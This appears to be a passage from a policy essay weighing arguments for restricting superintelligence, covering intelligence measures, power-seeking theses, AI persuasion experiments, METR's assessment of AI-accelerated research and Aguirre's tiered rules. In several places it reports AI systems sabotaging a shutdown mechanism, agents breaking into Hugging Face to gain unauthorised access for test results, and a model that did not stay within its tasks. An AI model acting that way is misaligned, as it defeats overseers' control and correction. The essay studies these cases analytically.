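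Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its "Critical" cyber capability but held back the successor because of this tendency, which none of the American or European legal thresholds measures.

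## The dispute over what makes intelligence dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whatever its makers intended. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and objects to treating it like "a separate species".

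Both sides expect AI to become more capable, but they disagree about what follows. The case for limiting capability draws on five assumptions:

- Intelligence is one quantity, so a regulator can rank systems by it.
- More intelligence brings more power over the world.
- Capable systems tend to seek power whatever their goals are.
- AI progress feeds on itself.
- Defenders cannot keep up with attackers.

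### Ranking intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen result. People do both in almost every domain, though usually less well than a specialised machine such as a chess program, which does both only in chess.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn this idea into a single number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagined giving an agent every task that a computer program could describe and adding up its results:

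intelligence = the sum, over all tasks, of 2⁻ᴷ × V.

V is the agent's expected score on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. However, K depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure entirely subjective.

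Ordinary tests have a similar weakness, because their rankings depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose one system scores 90 at programming and 40 at negotiation, while another scores 60 at both. If the skills count equally, the first system ranks higher, with an average of 65. If negotiation counts twice as much, the first system's average falls to about 57 and the second ranks higher. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence in terms of "most" domains, so its definition depends on choices like this. The Future of Life Institute's definition depends on them much less, because a system that beats everyone at essentially every task ranks first whatever the weights.

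AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension captures much of the variation in these scores, and offers two explanations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

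A law restricting only hacking would sacrifice little if developers could stop working on hacking and keep improving everything else. But if hacking depends on the same abilities as a model's other skills, limiting it would eventually limit the whole model. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which suggests that at least these two skills are closely connected.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence altogether. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them, because humans are unusually good at using tools. This argument fits an accountant with a spreadsheet, but it is less convincing for tasks like chess, where the best programs gain little from a human partner. AI agents now use tools too, so the ability is no longer unique to people.

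Persuasion objects to Miotti that nobody can ban something that does not exist. The objection has some force here, because there is no superintelligence to calibrate a test against. But a regulator can still test for particular abilities without knowing whether intelligence is one quantity.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model's power depends on its capability, but also on the accounts, money, machinery and legal permissions it can reach. For example, a model that could set interest rates better than any central banker would have no effect on them until somebody gave it the authority or it found a way to take it.

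Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain that runs from greater capability to greater power and then to loss of control. The blogger dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence treat the step from capability to power as more or less inevitable, so they concentrate on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can intervene at that step. For example, a bank can let an AI system propose payments but require a person to approve them, no matter how skilled the system is at finance.

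Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain power slowly. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* separate inventing a method from building products with it and from the time people take to adopt those products, and point to a "big gap between models and products". In a companion essay, he and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, a law that takes effect at a capability threshold uses the wrong test for danger.

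Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would act without permission. It could earn or steal money, pay people to do physical tasks and persuade others to help. They point out that humans came to dominate other animals, despite lacking sharper claws, because they could work out how to make weapons. But people did this together, by accumulating tools and institutions over thousands of years, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of where power comes from. An AI system might shorten that process by copying itself and using the tools people have already made.

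The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of the reply, since the agents gained access that nobody had given them, though the company later revoked much of it. Capability can evidently produce some power without permission, at least over computers, but that is far less than power over an army.

Physical limits also constrain what intelligence can do. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly, which limits prediction no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts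 that prediction has real limits but argues, from research on human expertise, that AI could still improve substantially on people. A system with limited power can still be dangerous if it is better than the people trying to stop it.

### Two predictions that people can test

Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits performance at many real tasks and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They therefore predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to "act against their own self-interest".

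The forecasting prediction looked likely to hold when they made it. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) compared people and language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, and expert forecasters beat the best model. By 2026, however, an AI forecaster had won a Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes builders who said their systems were beating prediction markets, including one who also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The post accepts their claims but acknowledges that the stock market result could be luck.

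These results weaken the prediction but do not refute it. Beating other tournament entrants does not show that an AI system could beat a trained team with its own software, and luck plays a large part in who finishes first among forecasters of similar skill. Self-reported profits are even weaker evidence. The best test would be for an AI system to compete against the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor described on a long series of questions about elections and wars.

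A more intelligent forecaster might clearly beat its rivals, but only by a small margin. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* warns against expecting miracles, although intelligence can help more with some questions than with others. Chance may decide a sports match, but the answer to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a good enough forecaster could work out.

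The evidence on persuasion is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. Those who did best could win up to £1,000. AI beat every group:

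| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the volume of information it provides, and may reflect its writing speed more than its intelligence. AI wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the richness of the facts also mattered more than the size of the model.

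In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but still not very close. The prediction concerns people acting against their own interest, as when a pensioner sends her savings to a fraudster or an engineer lets an AI system out of its test environment. People who change their minds about a policy aren't doing that, and people who give away money are doing so only in a narrow sense. The most anyone could lose was a pound, and many donors were presumably glad to help a children's charity. The human persuaders also had no AI to help them during the conversations. A canvasser who could paste in a model's arguments might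 have done as well as the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison with AI-assisted humans the most relevant one.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The distinction between capability and power also applies here. Hackenburg and colleagues add that great persuasive skill does not imply unlimited reach, since an AI system still has to get people to talk to it.

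These experiments do not directly test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. But people who expected human experts to match AI in ordinary debate were wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasive ability now looks doubtful.

### Whether capable systems seek power

A powerful system might still be harmless if it had no reason to use its power against people. Two theses support the fear that it would. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, stated both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012):

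- **Orthogonality:** more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
- **Instrumental convergence:** some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom's intermediate aims include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro made a similar argument earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system told to prove theorems, for example, can prove more with more computers and none if somebody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death.

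Orthogonality is the weaker thesis. If it is true, a brilliant system could have terrible goals, so high intelligence would not automatically make a machine kind. The thesis does not establish how likely developers are to build such a system.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open for later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

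Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If the agent ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine, so it will usually prefer to stay on. If one of those nine is the overthrow of humanity, there is only a 10% chance that the agent ranks it first. Preferring to keep its options open therefore usually doesn't mean that the agent prefers conquest.

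Bostrom's supporters can answer that the outcomes are not independent. If people are likely to interfere with whatever the agent wants, removing them may help with all nine. But this helps only if the agent can remove them at an acceptable risk, so the argument for power-seeking is stronger for a system that is already very powerful. A weaker system with the same goals might do better by cooperating.

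Developers reward helpful behaviour in training and usually get it, so they are not choosing goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers grow AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody knows what goals the training has produced. They compare this with evolution, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, a system might behave well in training because of a goal that would make it behave differently once it has more options.

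*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from Palisade Research, reports that some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some settings up to 97% of the time. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined an earlier version of the experiment. The sabotage stopped when they told the models plainly that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, so much of the sabotage may have come from unclear instructions.

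The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain that way. Many agents knew they were exceeding their task and sought access for the sake of a test result, as instrumental convergence would predict. But training had rewarded similar cheating. Their behaviour is therefore evidence that goal-directed systems can acquire power as a means to an end, but not that they will do so whatever their goals. Astra's clean result in OpenAI's honeypot test suggests that training can change this tendency, at least where developers know to look for it.

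### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation may help build the next one faster. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But help from AI does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose each generation takes h times as much work as the one before it, and AI makes the work s times faster with each generation. The time per generation then changes by a factor of h / s. If the first generation takes 12 months, these invented figures give very different results:

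| | h | s | Months for the first four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Progress slows down | 2.5 | 2 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

AI doubles the speed of research every time in both rows. The argument therefore needs evidence about how quickly the problems get harder, as well as evidence that AI speeds up research.

The best evidence on both comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's combined benchmark score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts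 to roughly two years of progress in one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. AI would therefore be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

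METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no sign of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding matters for estimating how quickly the problems will get harder, but it is less certain than the rest of the assessment. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Human researchers still direct the work, and most of the acceleration comes from AI assistance, with little yet from fully autonomous research.

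Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the data include models from other laboratories. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because the benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had risen again recently.

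Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that was preparing to sell shares.

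Employees' reports of their own productivity should count for less. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although the company's measured progress had only doubled. The users may be exaggerating, doing extra work of little value, or waiting for chips to run their experiments. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

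Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, each researcher's effective output had at least doubled (Kwa, 2026). That is a big assumption, since AI-written code may be longer, and others at METR disagree with him.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the whole trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly than in well-known forecasts. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures. His findings are compatible with METR's because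 METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and real research is often poorly specified.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that its own model, Claude, can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. A self-sustaining loop would also need that judgement, unless a very large number of mediocre experiments could replace it.

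AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the evidence leaves open whether this will become a runaway process. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public account "overall understates" the acceleration. If a developer with all the data can fail to notice that its models have crossed its own threshold, a regulator without similar access would have trouble enforcing any law on the subject, such as Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement. Measuring public models may not be enough, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities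 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Attackers have long had the advantage of choosing where to strike. If a company has 100 systems and each independently has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

Software developers have one advantage over attackers, which is that they can search their code for flaws before releasing it. Suppose a program has 200 flaws and the developer uses an AI model to find and fix 180 of them. Most of the flaws an attacker could have found with the same model will already be fixed, but an attacker with a better model might find ten of the remaining 20. Defence therefore depends on who has the better model, who gets it first and how quickly people install the fixes.

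Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents from any source. They think drastic measures meant to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting the best models to a few companies, for example, would leave other defenders without those models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which criticises their view, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

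How well defence works depends on the danger. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can update the human immune system that quickly. Persuasion may also be hard to defend against. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims, and those claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who knew more about the issue were only slightly better protected from AI's advantage.

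Yudkowsky and Soares object more fundamentally to relying on defence because engineers learn from failures, and the first one might kill everyone. Using other AI systems as guards would help only if those systems were trustworthy, and they say nobody knows how to make them so. The argument about learning from failures works only if a single failure is final. The break-ins of 2026 were not, and whether another failure would be depends on how much power one system can acquire before people respond.

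### What each restriction has to assume

No restriction needs all five assumptions in their strongest form, and some need hardly any:

| Restriction | Ranking | Capability brings power | Power-seeking | Progress feeds on itself | Defenders fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | To define the limit | Yes | Yes, unless the fear is misuse | Only if there will be little warning | Yes |
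| Ban on AI that could build a superintelligence | To define the end point | Yes | Yes, unless the fear is misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that can hack | No | Only over computers | No | No | Only in cybersecurity |
| Duty to report tests and incidents | No | It might | They might | It might | They might |

A permanent ban depends on the most assumptions because it forbids a system forever, including any version that people could control. If superintelligence turned out to have little power of its own, or if training could reliably remove its tendency to seek power, the main reason for the ban would disappear. A reporting duty remains useful even if every assumption is false, since the reports would help to show that they are false.

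Critics sometimes multiply the probabilities of the assumptions behind the argument. If five independent assumptions are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. The true figure could be higher because the assumptions are not independent. For example, a system that can improve itself quickly is also more likely to overwhelm defenders. A ban also does not require certainty under the break-even rule for restrictions. The multiplication is more useful for showing that an argument with many steps can be less probable than any one of them.

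Some of the disagreement disappears in the near term. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people with opposed long-term forecasts agreed that AI would mostly behave as a normal technology until something like strong artificial general intelligence appeared, and that their near-term policy priorities overlapped considerably. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Someone can therefore think that AI is a normal technology and still want a good deal of regulation.

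### Restricting a combination of traits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be extremely intelligent at one task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would leave most such systems available and apply the strictest rules where all three traits are high, which avoids ranking systems on a single scale.

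His rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the traits. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of them before training it and show that it is safe before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, they would need approval before training and would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. He would also ban systems that take more than 10²⁷ operations to train or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until governments agreed internationally to lift the limit. That training limit is a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

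Limiting the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence fits the five assumptions better than limiting intelligence alone. Autonomy lets a system act on its own intermediate aims, and generality lets it move from one source of power to another. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions depends on people to carry out its ideas. Aguirre's approach would therefore preserve many of the scientific benefits that critics of a ban fear losing.

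Autonomy is also the easiest of the three traits to add. A developer or customer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it run in a loop. The regulator would therefore have to consider what people could readily build around a model as well as the product on sale. Companies also have strong reasons to combine the traits, because an assistant that can complete a whole project is worth more than one that waits for instructions at every step.

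The trigger would also put a narrow system built only to attack computers in a lower tier than a general assistant, even if the narrow system was more likely to be used in a crime. Such a system could be highly skilled and autonomous without being general. Aguirre's proposal mainly addresses loss of control, so a legislature worried about hacking would need a separate rule.
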